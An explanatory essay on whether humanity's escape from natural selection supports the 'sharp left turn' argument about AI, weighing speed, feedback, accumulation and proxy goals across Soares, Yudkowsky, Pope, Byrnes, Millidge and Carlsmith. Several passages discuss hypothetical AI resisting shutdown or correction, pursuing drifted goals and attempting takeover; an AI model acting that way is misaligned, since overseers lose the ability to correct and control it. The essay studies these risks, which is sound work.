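# Which feature of lifetime learning let human capability escape natural selection

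## Two learning processes and four explanations

Natural selection shaped the human brain over millions of years, and people have since used that brain for things that selection never favoured, such as spaceflight and birth control. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a precedent. Developers shape an AI system from outside, much as selection shaped people, and these writers expect that such a system could come to do things its developers neither trained it to do nor wanted. Others accept the history but deny that it bears on AI. Much of the disagreement is about which feature of human learning let people depart from what selection favoured. It may be that learning is fast, that it draws on information that never reaches selection, that knowledge outlives the people who find it, or that people rarely want to have as many descendants as possible.

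### The outer loop and the inner loop

Members of a species carry different genes, and some of these differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Through natural selection, the genes of individuals who leave more offspring become more common in the next generation. This process takes one step per generation. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares it to reinforcement learning, in which a learner comes to repeat whatever has earned it a reward. In evolution, the reward is the number of offspring.

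An animal learns throughout its life as experience strengthens or weakens the connections between its nerve cells. Zador speaks of an outer "evolution" loop and an inner "learning" loop because a lifetime of learning fits inside a single step of selection.

Most behaviour comes from both loops, though one sometimes dominates. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a young mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents, so the form of the burrow comes from the outer loop. A rat pup, by contrast, begins to form a mental map the first time it explores outside the nest. The capacity to make maps is innate, but the content of each map has to come from experience.

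The human genome is too small to list every connection in a human brain. Zador estimates that the brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than a thousand connections each, or at least 10^14 connections. Specifying the target of each connection takes about 37 bits, so the full list would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome holds roughly one gigabyte, or about 8 × 10^9 bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar estimate for the cortex alone and puts the shortfall at five to six orders of magnitude. The genome instead carries rules for wiring a brain, including a brain that learns.

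The Moon landings are the standard illustration of how much the inner loop can add. Nate Soares (2022) points out in *A central AI alignment problem* that humanity did not first need many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died off. The engineers learned their trade within their own lifetimes, using brains that natural selection had shaped for other tasks.

### Fitness, proxies and changed surroundings

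Biologists measure success in the outer loop by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an individual's genes spread, counting copies that relatives pass on. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the idea its usual form, which Wild and West (2026) restate in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. If a behaviour leaves an animal with *c* fewer offspring and gives a relative *b* more, selection favours it when *rb* is greater than *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings, one eighth for cousins). For example, selection favours a bird giving up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more, because half of three is more than one. Each offspring counts only once, so any extra chicks the bird raises with a neighbour's help count toward the neighbour's inclusive fitness, not the bird's.

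Wild and West say that organisms appear *as if* designed to maximise their inclusive fitness, which they call a useful approximation. This description doesn't specify what motivates the animal. An ape eats because it is hungry, without any notion of gene copies. Hunger is a proxy, meaning something a learner pursues that was correlated with fitness in the conditions where selection shaped it.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto used a small simulation to show why proxies arise. Their simulated agents lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The agents learned during their lives from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state and so determines what the agent learns to seek.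 The experimenters tried 3,240 such rules over lifetimes of 75,000 steps and compared the resulting fitness. The best rule gave a penalty of 0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, and 0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every rule that beat the best one based only on hunger penalised thirst. But some rules made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents kept themselves well watered at the expense of fitness.

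In that experiment the researchers computed the fitness scores themselves. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a version closer to nature, with both loops in one model. Agents inherit a reward function from a parent, learn from it, pass a mutated copy to their young, and die of hunger or old age.

A proxy for fitness is reliable only while the circumstances that link it to fitness last. Machine learning researchers call it a distribution shift when a learner meets situations unlike the ones that shaped it. Biologists use a similar concept, evolutionary mismatch. For example, women in industrial societies reach puberty earlier, have their first child later and breastfeed less than their Paleolithic ancestors did (Place and Yan, 2026, *An evolutionary medicine perspective on the design of non-hormonal contraceptives for women*). Some shifts come from outside, as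 when the climate cools or a new predator arrives, while others are caused by the learners themselves. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, puts ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control in this second group because people invented them.

### The counterparts in AI

An artificial neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and the weights hold what the network has learned. In training, developers run the network on a very large number of examples or tasks and score its outputs. After each batch, an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the score.

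A trained system can keep learning while it is in use. In in-context learning, the model improves by using material in its current input, such as a manual or a record of its own failed attempts, without any change to its weights. On its own, this improvement lasts only as long as the material stays in the input. In continual learning, what the system learns after release lasts, either because its weights change or because it stores a memory it can consult later.

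In this comparison, training by developers is the outer loop, and the learning that the trained system then does itself is the inner loop. Others draw the comparison differently. Zador thinks training a network has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning. Byrnes compares training to a human lifetime, and evolution to the researchers' search for a few good settings in the code. The choice matters because it determines whether a fast inner loop is something AI developers already supervise during training or something that begins after training ends.

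In AI, alignment means that a system pursues what its developers intend. Natural selection has no intentions, so the word applies to people only by analogy. Human aims would count as aligned with selection if they tracked inclusive fitness.

The sharp left turn is Soares's prediction that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it trained on, but its alignment will not carry over with them. In this scenario, the good behaviour that developers saw in training turns out to have been shallow, and they can no longer direct a very capable system.

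### Four questions about the human case

Soares and others support this prediction with human history. Their argument could depend on any of four things in that history, and each answers a different question.

1. *How fast did learning run?* On the speed version, capability escaped because the inner loop ran much faster than the outer loop. A person can change a method several times in an afternoon, while gene frequencies shift once a generation.
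2. *What corrected it?* On the feedback version, capability escaped because signals that selection never received corrected the inner loop. A potter whose jar cracks in the kiln can see where it cracked. All that registers in selection is how many descendants the potter leaves.
3. *What was kept?* On the accumulation version, capability escaped because each generation kept and extended what the one before had learned. The share that gets through is the retention.
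4. *What was it aimed at?* On the proxy version, behaviour escaped because people pursue things that once went with fitness, and selection could not correct these aims in time.

Writers tend to combine these explanations. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, relies on speed and accumulation. He argues that in most species, a generation performs billions of steps of learning, and the results are lost when it dies. Human culture passed some of those results to the next generation, and only then did the existing speed of lifetime learning begin to matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on feedback and proxies. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he observes that a false belief leads to predictions that fail, whereas nothing comparable happens to an aim that has drifted from reproduction.

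Feedback includes more than the potter example suggests. Byrnes divides it into judgement by new evidence from outside and judgement by a thinker's own sense of whether an idea is coherent. His example of the second kind is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens, who come out knowing more mathematics without any experiments or new data. Natural selection has nothing like this second kind of feedback.

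The definitions also overlap in one place, because "in time" in the proxy version is a claim about speed. Aims that no longer track fitness would matter much less if selection could correct them as quickly as circumstances changed.

### Contraception, four ways

The history of contraception has room for all four versions.

Retention lets people use methods that others discovered. According to *Non-Hormonal Contraception*, an Egyptian papyrus of about 1825 BCE gives a recipe for a contraceptive suppository containing crocodile dung, and another papyrus from about three centuries later recommends honey and acacia. Fermented acacia can yield a form of lactic acid, so the later recipe may have worked. Much later, vulcanised rubber and then latex made cheap condoms possible. Without retention, couples today would have only the methods they could discover for themselves. But the methods people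 retain are not always good ones. *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use*, a study of rural Poland, notes that the methods a community settles on often depend on its past choices, and that women who rely on their social networks for information may not end up with the most effective ones.

Feedback explains why the methods improved. The first contraceptive pill on the American market, Enovid, contained 150 micrograms of estrogen and caused serious side effects. Modern pills contain 20 to 50 micrograms, and *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis* gives the danger of blood clots as one reason for the reduction. Doctors could count clots, and manufacturers could change the dose. Users also respond to side effects. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* (Alvergne and Stevens, 2021) reports that one in five women worldwide who have used modern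 contraception stop while they still want to avoid pregnancy, mainly because of side effects. These women tell others what they have learned, but some of the beliefs that spread this way are wrong. *Does the Belief That Contraceptive Use Causes Infertility Actually Affect Use?*, a study of two Kenyan villages, cites earlier research in which beliefs and attitudes spread from person to person more than the behaviour itself did.

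Speed explains why genes could not keep up. Clinical trials of the pill began in Puerto Rico in 1956, and American regulators approved it in 1960, well within a single human generation. If each trial had taken a generation, people might still have developed the pill eventually, but selection would have had as many steps as the researchers did. The difference in speed is smaller for family limitation as a whole, since Europe's fertility decline began about two centuries before the pill.

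To explain why anyone wanted a contraceptive, we need the proxy version. Sex is pleasant, and for most of human history that pleasure led to births often enough that humans didn't need to evolve a desire for descendants as such. People also care about health, comfort and standing, which having children can reduce. A species whose members wanted above all to spread their genes could invent the pill just as quickly if it had the same chemistry, clinical trials and libraries. But its members would take the pill only when a pause between births left them with more surviving descendants.

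### Two meanings of "escape"

"Escape" can mean that people gained abilities that selection did not build, or that they behave in ways that no longer serve their fitness. Contraception is a vivid example, but it is easy to misread because a woman who has one child and then takes the pill permanently has escaped in both senses.

A new ability and a loss of fitness often occur separately. Alvergne and Stevens describe women in rural Gambia who use modern contraception to recover between births, so that they can better bear later pregnancies. The ability is new and did not evolve by selection, but this use of it may well increase fitness. Fitness can also fall without any new ability, as when an animal's habitat changes and it leaves fewer young because it goes on behaving exactly as its ancestors did.

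The speed, feedback and accumulation versions mainly explain new abilities, while the proxy version explains behaviour. The sharp left turn predicts both kinds of escape for AI, with abilities that nobody trained and aims that nobody intended, so a writer who has explained the Moon landings still has to explain condom use.

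## What the sharp left turn argument needs from human history

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the Moon landings and the condom as parts of one event. People gained abilities that selection had never built, and their aims came no closer to fitness in the process. Both writers expect something similar of AI. Their texts contain three predictions, though, and a reader can accept one without the others:

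- (a) the learner's abilities rise abruptly;
- (b) those abilities reach domains in which the outer loop never trained it;
- (c) the intended goals do not follow the abilities into those domains.

An AI system that slowly taught itself chemistry and stayed obedient throughout would confirm only (b). The danger Soares describes comes from (b) and (c) together, while (a) mostly determines how much time people have to notice and respond.

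### What the two texts claim

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and several of them draw on human evolution. In the fifteenth, Yudkowsky describes the rise of modern humans as a takeoff of about 50,000 years. He notes that even farming, which arrived some 40,000 years in, did not immediately separate what people did from what served their fitness. The separation came later, when a great deal of technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly compared with the pace of selection. People had also begun to reflect on themselves more, and culture increasingly shaped them, so many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. This passage combines the speed version with the accumulation version, since the technology and culture that arrived so quickly had outlived the people who began them.

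In the sixteenth entry of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky uses the proxy version of the argument, in which a training process can score behaviour by an exact, simple rule and still produce a learner that doesn't have that rule as its goal. His evidence is that natural selection scored people only on fitness, yet people do not pursue fitness.

In the twenty-first entry, which contains the feedback version, he extends the point about failed predictions from single beliefs to a learner's method of forming beliefs. A learner with a faulty method makes repeated bad predictions, and training repairs the method. But an aim that produces the right behaviour in every tested case and the wrong behaviour elsewhere gives training no error to correct. A competent thinker could also hold any of endlessly many aims without contradiction, and no observation favours one over another. He concludes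 that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that they keep working in situations less like those in training.

The next entry fits none of the four versions. In it Yudkowsky says that a fairly simple structure lies behind general intelligence but not behind good aims. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an invented pessimist and an invented optimist about AI, gives a helpful example. Suppose someone searches for the shortest program that does clock arithmetic correctly on every number up to a googol (10^100). Countless programs would pass that test and then go wrong on larger numbers. The shortest would probably stay right, because the most compact way to pass is to actually do the arithmetic. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* applies this idea to neural networks, whose training leans toward simple solutions. That leaning helps intelligent behaviour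 carry over to new situations more than it helps behaviour in line with human values. An AI could therefore fail to act on human values in a new situation even if it understood perfectly well what its supervisors wanted.

Soares pictures capability as an attractor well, a basin that a ball rolls into from many starting points. Different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so different learners end up thinking in similar ways. But the well doesn't determine what goals that thinking serves, and no second well pulls those goals toward the developers' own. Feedback explains why learners converge on similar ways of thinking, and the proxy version explains which goals they end up with.

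He illustrates this with an imaginary company whose AI has learned, in video games, to pursue goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. It also answers moral dilemmas correctly. Then its abilities grow rapidly. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, because wishful thinking would hurt its performance in any domain. But its training to accept removal fails, because a system that plans well toward almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on.

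Soares says little about speed. His point about rocket engineers is that spaceflight required no rounds of selection at all, rather than that learning was faster than selection. He also says that the turn does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. Humans cannot redesign their own brains, yet they have far surpassed the other animals. As evidence of abruptness, he cites measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight, which rose sharply for life on Earth once humans had machines. He mentions the objection that culture gave humans this power, and that nothing growing up inside an existing culture could repeat the feat, but he declines to argue the point. This leaves a gap, because no single person could have invented those machines from nothing.

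### Six premises

Neither writer sets the argument out formally. A reconstruction from both texts needs about six premises.

1. An outer loop scores behaviour in the situations it covers, so learners with different aims can score equally well.
2. Some ways of thinking work in a great many domains, and an outer loop that favours success in enough of them will eventually produce a learner that thinks in those ways.
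3. Evidence, and the learner's own checking, then correct its beliefs and methods in domains the outer loop never covered.
4. What the learner finds out stays available to build on, so it comes to have options that did not exist when the outer loop shaped it.
5. Nothing corrects its aims in these new situations before the difference matters.
6. The new options arrive quickly compared with the steps of the outer loop.

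Conclusion (b) follows from premises 2, 3 and 4, and conclusion (c) from premises 1, 4 and 5. Conclusion (a) does little more than restate premise 6, which premises 3 and 4 explain.

Human history is the only case before AI in which an outer loop produced a general intelligence, as Yudkowsky stresses. A single case can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs or how it would vary with a different outer loop. Premise 1 illustrates this limit. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* grants that scoring behaviour leaves the aim open, but says that how open depends on the amount of scoring. The only guidance from natural selection was which gene variants became more common, whereas developers can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, and fewer aims fit all the cases as they specify more.

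The pessimist replies that early humans, too, would have looked like good maximisers of fitness to anyone watching. The optimist doubts this, because aliens who studied early humans and asked what they would do with advanced technology could have guessed that they would pursue sex, sugar and fun. These proxies for fitness were already visible to an observer who looked at what people enjoyed as well as how many children they had. Human history can't settle whether developers can examine an AI in this way.

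### Removing one feature at a time

A conclusion does not depend on one of the four features if it still follows without that feature. For each feature, the table gives the result for people who lack it but have the other three, insofar as it can be removed without damaging the rest.

| Feature removed | (a) Abrupt rise | (b) Untrained domains | (c) Goals do not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fails, measured against selection | Holds, but much later | Depends on why selection left the aims uncorrected |
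| Feedback | Fails | Fails almost entirely | Much weaker |
| Accumulation | Fails | Holds for what one lifetime can teach | Holds where surroundings change by themselves |
| Proxies | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The first feature to consider is speed. People who needed a whole generation to test each idea, but who kept the results, would still reach the Moon after an immensely long time. Natural selection would take as many steps in that time as their research did, so none of their progress would be abrupt relative to the pace of selection.

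Whether removing speed also removes (c) depends on why selection failed to correct people's aims in time. Perhaps selection was only too slow, and a stronger desire for children would have spread given enough generations after contraception appeared. In that case (c) goes away along with speed. Or perhaps selection could not have corrected the aims at any speed. Joe Carlsmith gives a reason of this second kind in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Until recently nobody had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not make people desire it. Carlsmith is right about fitness in the strict sense, but people have always had a concept of children, and an overwhelming desire for many surviving children would have had most of the same effect. His reason therefore explains why people don't aim at fitness itself, but not why a better proxy did not spread.

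Removing feedback does the most damage. Learners now get only the information that selection uses, which is how many descendants each of them leaves. A potter can still alter the kiln a dozen times in an afternoon, but has to wait decades for a result, which doesn't show which alteration helped. Speed is lost too, because people can't correct a method faster than they get feedback on it. They could still copy the habits of those with large families, but they would never begin to develop rocketry that way. Habits that lowered fertility would also tend to disappear from the shared culture, so (c) weakens along with the rest.

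It is also possible to remove only one of Byrnes's two kinds of feedback, outside evidence or judgement. People could still do mathematics without outside evidence, but without judgement they would be left with blind trial and error. Selection works this way, and it works only on problems that allow an enormous number of attempts. Byrnes thinks judgement is the scarcer of the two in most research, because it determines which measurements are worth making and what to conclude from them. He points out that in any field some scientists have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others.

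Without accumulation, people would start afresh each generation, as Pope says most other species do. A person could still pick up a skill that selection never favoured, so a modest form of (b) would remain. A modest form of (c) would remain too, since a cooling climate can separate a proxy from fitness even if the learner does nothing. But people would no longer change their surroundings themselves.

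An AI can meet this condition more easily than the word "generation" suggests, because a single system with a lasting memory can build on its own results for as long as it runs, without a successor. Accumulation also depends on feedback. Byrnes notes that when ideas spread and nobody weeds out the bad ones, nonsense proliferates.

Finally, if people wanted inclusive fitness for its own sake, conclusions (a) and (b) would still hold for them, as they do for the imagined species that could invent the pill as quickly as humans did. Conclusion (c) would fail, however much speed, feedback or accumulation their learning had. Proxies are not sufficient for (c) either, because early humans had much the same proxies as people today and behaved, on the whole, in ways that served their fitness. Conclusion (c) requires both a proxy and a change of circumstances. Feedback and accumulation matter to (c)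 when they help the learners cause that change themselves.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* can deny (c) even with proxies in place. We say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, though we could also say the cows are bred for fitness, since the fittest cows on that farm are the ones the farmer keeps. If we describe nature in the first way, it bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, win allies and avoid disease, and it got roughly that. No fact about human history rules out this description, because selection intended nothing.

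Developers, however, do intend something, so they cannot make the same argument. If a company wants an AI that accepts correction and gets one that resists it, describing the training differently does not make it a success.

### A designer who leaves

Byrnes thinks evolution is a loose comparison for AI training, and he replaces it with a story about a demigod named Ev. She lives 100,000 years ago and wants to design humans with high inclusive fitness. Fitness is relative and the whole species can't be above average, so she wants each person to do about as well as they could if everyone else stayed the same. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, then adds drives to steer it, such as pain to keep them from injury and a pleasure in sweet food that grows when they are hungry. She tries the design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it, leaves, and returns in 2025.

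Much of human behavior is not what one would expect from natural selection for spreading genes. People care about the position of Jupiter and the details of their tattoos. Some dislike their evolved drives and take drugs to change their appetite or attention. Selection favored a taste for novelty because it led people to explore their surroundings, and they now explore imaginary landscapes on a screen. Nobody bids their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, as people who wanted to spread their genes would.

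Byrnes stipulates that 5,000 generations are too few for any appreciable new evolution. This is an assumption of the story, not a finding about human genetics, but it helps isolate the role of speed. Ev's outer loop ended when she left, so there is no ratio between the speed of learning and the speed of selection. If people had learned ten times more slowly, Ev could have stayed away for a million years and come back to much the same scene. Conclusions (b) and (c) both hold because of feedback, accumulation and proxies.

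Speed still matters in one way, because what Ev finds depends on how much people learn between her visits. If she had visited every decade, she would have seen the first condoms while they were rare and could have adjusted some human drives in response. For AI, then, the important ratio is how much the system learns relative to its supervisors' ability to inspect and correct it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay calls this room for drift "slack", and compares learning methods that make a correction after every move in a game with ones that wait until the game is over. Byrnes asked what would determine the amount of slack in a real AI system, and the commenter did not yet have a formal answer.

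The story also makes (a) less important. Byrnes expects that Ev would be even more shocked if she left again and came back after another 100,000 years, because people would have kept creating new circumstances for themselves. On his account, the sharp left turn is the point when AI systems begin to learn in this open-ended way on their own. He guesses that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run and may take a couple of years.

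Whether Ev should be disappointed is a separate question, which Byrnes considers unanswerable because she is fictional and anyone can decide what she really wanted. His argument requires only that she be surprised. This is a weaker claim than (c), since a surprising outcome may be welcome, but it is still worrying for a developer who has to get the drives right before leaving.

### Judging an outcome and bringing it about

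Opponents of the argument claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging outcomes is easier than producing them, so an AI's grasp of what people value should extend further than its abilities. Byrnes, summarising Millidge and Pope together, gives the example of a super-plague, which nearly everyone already knows they are against even though hardly anyone knows how to make one.

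Millidge starts from a common way of training chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. The second model, called the reward model, is often a small addition on top of the large model's internal states, and developers spend little effort on it. Millidge reasons that if such a small addition is enough, judging must be easy compared with acting. Language models, which are trained on a great deal of human discussion of ethics, also distinguish ethical from unethical conduct about as well as people do.

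The other reasons are more general. Someone judging an uncertain situation can assume the worst and usually do fine, but someone trying to bring about a particular result has to handle the uncertainty in just the right way. Checking a mathematical proof is typically much easier than finding one. Millidge says that most human troubles come from not knowing what one wants or not being able to get it, and few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Young children know when things are not going as they would like long before they can do much about it.

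The evidence from reward models is limited. A reward model needs only a small addition to a large model because it draws on everything the large model has already learned. This shows that a model needs little more to judge what it already understands, but not that it can judge what it doesn't understand. Millidge also admits that a reward model has weak spots, which a more powerful system may find when trained directly against it.

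Pope says that a system can teach itself a subject only if it is better at recognising good work than at producing it, because it can then produce many attempts and learn from the best. If he is right, this gap between judging and doing also causes ability to spread to new domains. Millidge offers the gap as evidence against (c), but it would then also be part of the case for (b), which complicates matters for Pope's own side.

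Another difficulty is that the super-plague is easy to judge because it comes with a label. Yudkowsky worries about plans whose consequences people can't work out because the AI that made them knows things its overseers do not. One example is a long DNA sequence with no description of what it will do. The overseers could ask the AI to explain, but as Byrnes points out in the discussion under his essay, the AI would then choose which facts are relevant and which comparisons are apt, and those choices already involve values.

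The other difficulty is that knowing what someone values is different from caring about it. The human case does seem to favour Soares here. People now understand inclusive fitness, and could in principle eat and have sex only so far as it serves their genes, but understanding this goal has made almost nobody want to adopt it. Soares observes that cleverer people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of good food with a calculation.

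In his reply to Millidge and Pope, Byrnes grants that if an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful, that motivation can guide it in a wide range of situations, even when it is far more capable than any human. But he questions whether the motivation would be robust. A system that keeps making discoveries keeps changing its options and the concepts it uses to think about them. A motive that worked well under the old options may attach to something quite different under the new ones, much as a person who used to climb hills for the view may now get the same satisfaction from a video game.

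Byrnes considers three ways this might turn out well. First, people might stay involved in every round of discovery and clarify their wishes as they go. He thinks people were using AI this way when he wrote, in January 2025, but he doubts that it will last. Second, the AI might apply its inventiveness only to the task at hand, such as designing a protein, and never to new ways of satisfying its own drives. He considers this neither safe by default nor hopeless. Third, developers might do better than Ev by using tools she lacked, for example by finding the concept of human flourishing inside the AI and making that its explicit goal. There is no precedent for how such a goal would hold up through repeated changes of outlook, and he leans pessimistic, without much confidence.

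The two sides are partly answering different questions. Millidge gives good reasons to expect that an AI will know what people would say about a new situation if someone described it to them fairly, but conclusion (c) is about what the AI will pursue. Millidge's argument therefore also requires that training tie the AI's motives to its understanding, and Millidge acknowledges not fully knowing how that works in systems that act partly on learned habit.

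### The 2025 book and Carlsmith's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's thesis as the claim that whoever builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the comparison with evolution in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", which *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* identifies as the main argument that current training methods cannot produce the intended goals.

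However, the emphasis has moved to the difficulty of prediction. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu report that the book uses ice cream and the peacock's tail to make this point. Nobody watching evolution at an early stage could easily have predicted either one, and nobody can easily predict what an AI will want once it has more power. This is the proxy version of the argument, and it has little to do with speed. A peacock's tail involves no technology or culture, so the example supports the claim that outer loops produce unexpected traits, but it doesn't support (a) or (b).

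The book also adds a premise that doesn't come from human history, which is that an AI with a large and complicated mix of preferences will probably have at least one open-ended preference that more matter and energy would always satisfy a little better. Soares described the last step of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

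Carlsmith, who was about to take a job at Anthropic when he wrote his essay, agrees that AI systems may well have strange motives, and that a world reshaped by extreme pursuit of slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing to humans. But he disagrees about how much has to go right. The book's argument applies to an AI that people would trust to run the future without further correction. Carlsmith wants to build a more modest AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, and he argues that this goal tolerates more error.

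He draws a comparison with image classifiers, which sort pictures differently from human vision. A carefully altered image can fool a classifier without fooling a person, but classifiers are still reliable enough to use, including on pictures unlike those in training. In the same way, an AI's reasons for refusing to deceive its users need not resemble a human's, so long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets.

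Carlsmith also questions the step from an open-ended preference to a takeover. Whether an AI tries to seize power depends on how much it wants what power would bring. It depends equally on how content the AI is with its permitted options, how averse it is to the methods a takeover would require, and how much it minds the consequences of failing. One open-ended preference is enough to make an AI attempt a takeover only if doing so has almost no downside for the AI. That may be true for a vastly superhuman system, but Carlsmith doubts it is true for the intermediate systems that he hopes will help with safety research.

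Much here depends on motives that concern actions rather than long-term results. An agent that refuses to lie will refuse now, even if telling one lie today would save it from telling five later. Carlsmith would like AIs to treat instructions this way, so that an AI obeys an order to shut down even though it will then follow no further instructions. Humans have motives of this kind, and selection presumably helped produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the evolution argument offers little evidence about how robust these motives are, because it compares people's behaviour with a single long-term quantity.

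Carlsmith's point about natural selection and missing concepts has more force for AI than it had for humans. Language models learn what people mean by honesty and harmlessness from human writing, before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so developers already have concepts to attach motives to. Carlsmith concedes that an AI can understand these concepts without being motivated by them. He claims only that learning them early makes them more likely to shape what the AI wants.

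The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat each incident of bad AI behaviour as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as a sign that it is easier than they thought. Soares had already partly answered this in 2022. He wrote that chimps follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but that this gives no reason to think a more intelligent chimp would give up its hunger drive for the sake of fitness. He accepted that, as a consequence, sceptics of his view would probably remain sceptical until it was too late. But if good behaviour before the turn is uninformative, bad behaviour before it can't be very informative either, and the argument depends even more on the human case.

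After Carlsmith's critique, (c) splits into two claims. The first is that an AI's aims will differ in some respect from the intended ones, which the human case makes plausible and Carlsmith largely grants. The second is that the difference will be disastrous, which depends heavily on how many options the AI has. Carlsmith takes seriously the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor", in which an AI that will not lie, but has a thousand routes to power, may find one that involves no lying. Its scruples are more likely to stop it if it has fewer routes. According to Premise 4, a learner that keeps what it discovers will go on finding new routes, so people would have to maintain the safety Carlsmith hopes for as the list grows, while being able to check only part of it at a time.

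## Estimates of speed and feedback

Whether people gained their abilities abruptly depends on how fast learning moved compared with selection. In April 2023, Pope estimated the ratio by supposing that a brain makes two updates (small revisions of what it has learned) per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One brain would then make about 1.26 billion updates in the roughly 631 million seconds of a generation, while selection takes a single step. Most of what a person learns is lost when they die, but if even one part in 10,000 reaches later generations, that is still about 126,000 updates per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

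### What Pope's number assumes

Pope offers the two updates a second and the one part in 10,000 as cautious guesses. Nobody has measured either, and the answer is proportional to both. In the discussion under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he puts the gap at five to nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in one reply and at about nine in another. Nine matches the raw count of updates, and five matches the count after the discount for lost knowledge.

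The estimate depends most on a third assumption, that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. Pope justifies this by arguing that the brain probably uses a better learning method than evolution does. That may well be true on average, but many updates go into things that every child has to learn again, such as walking and recognising faces. The arithmetic doesn't rule out that it takes 126,000 of the updates that get passed on to match one generation of selection, in which case culture and selection would advance at the same pace.

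Pope also compares a single brain with the gene pool of a whole population. Counting everybody's brain would raise the total enormously, but it would include duplicate discoveries, and a thousand potters who each discover the same glaze add only one glaze to their culture.

One commenter on the essay thinks the size of the gap doesn't matter, because the sharp left turn argument is about what a system can do once it reaches human level, such as reflecting on itself or having an idea nobody has had before, rather than how much optimisation got it there. That seems right about Soares, who says little about speed. But Pope's number is still worth checking against measurements, because it could explain why the human rise looks so sudden.

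### Pots, spear points and jaws

Archaeologists can measure how fast culture changed in things that survive in the ground. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) collected 573 rates of change in artefacts and compared them with 503 rates for animal bodies that other researchers had compiled. Each artefact rate is for a single dimension, such as the length of a stone point, the thickness of a pot's wall or the depth of a pit house. The animal rates come from both fossils and living populations.

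Perreault expressed all of them in darwins, a unit of proportional change. If a trait measures *x*₁ at first and *x*₂ later, and Δ*t* is the time between the two in millions of years, the rate is the absolute value of (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / Δ*t*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a style of pot whose wall thickens from 5 to 5.5 millimetres over a century changes at about 950 darwins. Because the unit is proportional, it allows rates for pots to be compared with rates for jawbones.

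Measured rates of change fall as the interval between measurements grows, because increases and decreases cancel out over a long interval and a trait that already suits its purpose stays the same. The plain averages are 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but they don't account for this effect, so their ratio of only about 1.5 is a misleading measure of how much faster culture changes. Perreault therefore plotted each rate against its interval on logarithmic scales, fitted one line for artefacts and another for animals, and compared the lines at the same interval.

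| Interval | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Ratio | Typical change in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1 | 1% for both |
| One year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 | 2.2% and 1.5% |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 60.85 | 5.7 | 42% and 6% |

Many of the animals breed far more often than people do, so selection has more generations to act on them in the same time. To see how fast selection could work in a species that breeds as slowly as ours, Perreault recalculated the rates per generation. He counted 20 years as a human generation and left out the fossils because nobody has good generation times for them. The gap between the lines was now 3.91 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 50. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich cite this factor as how much faster pots, points and houses changed than mandibles, molars and femurs.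 They mistakenly describe the animal traits as fossils, which this analysis excluded.

Evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues later seemed to find no gap between the speeds of cultural and biological evolution. They measured changes in American chart songs, nineteenth-century novels, articles in a medical journal and car models. According to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), these changed about as fast as most of a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches. The samples included 17,094 songs and 2,210 cars, according to Scientific American.

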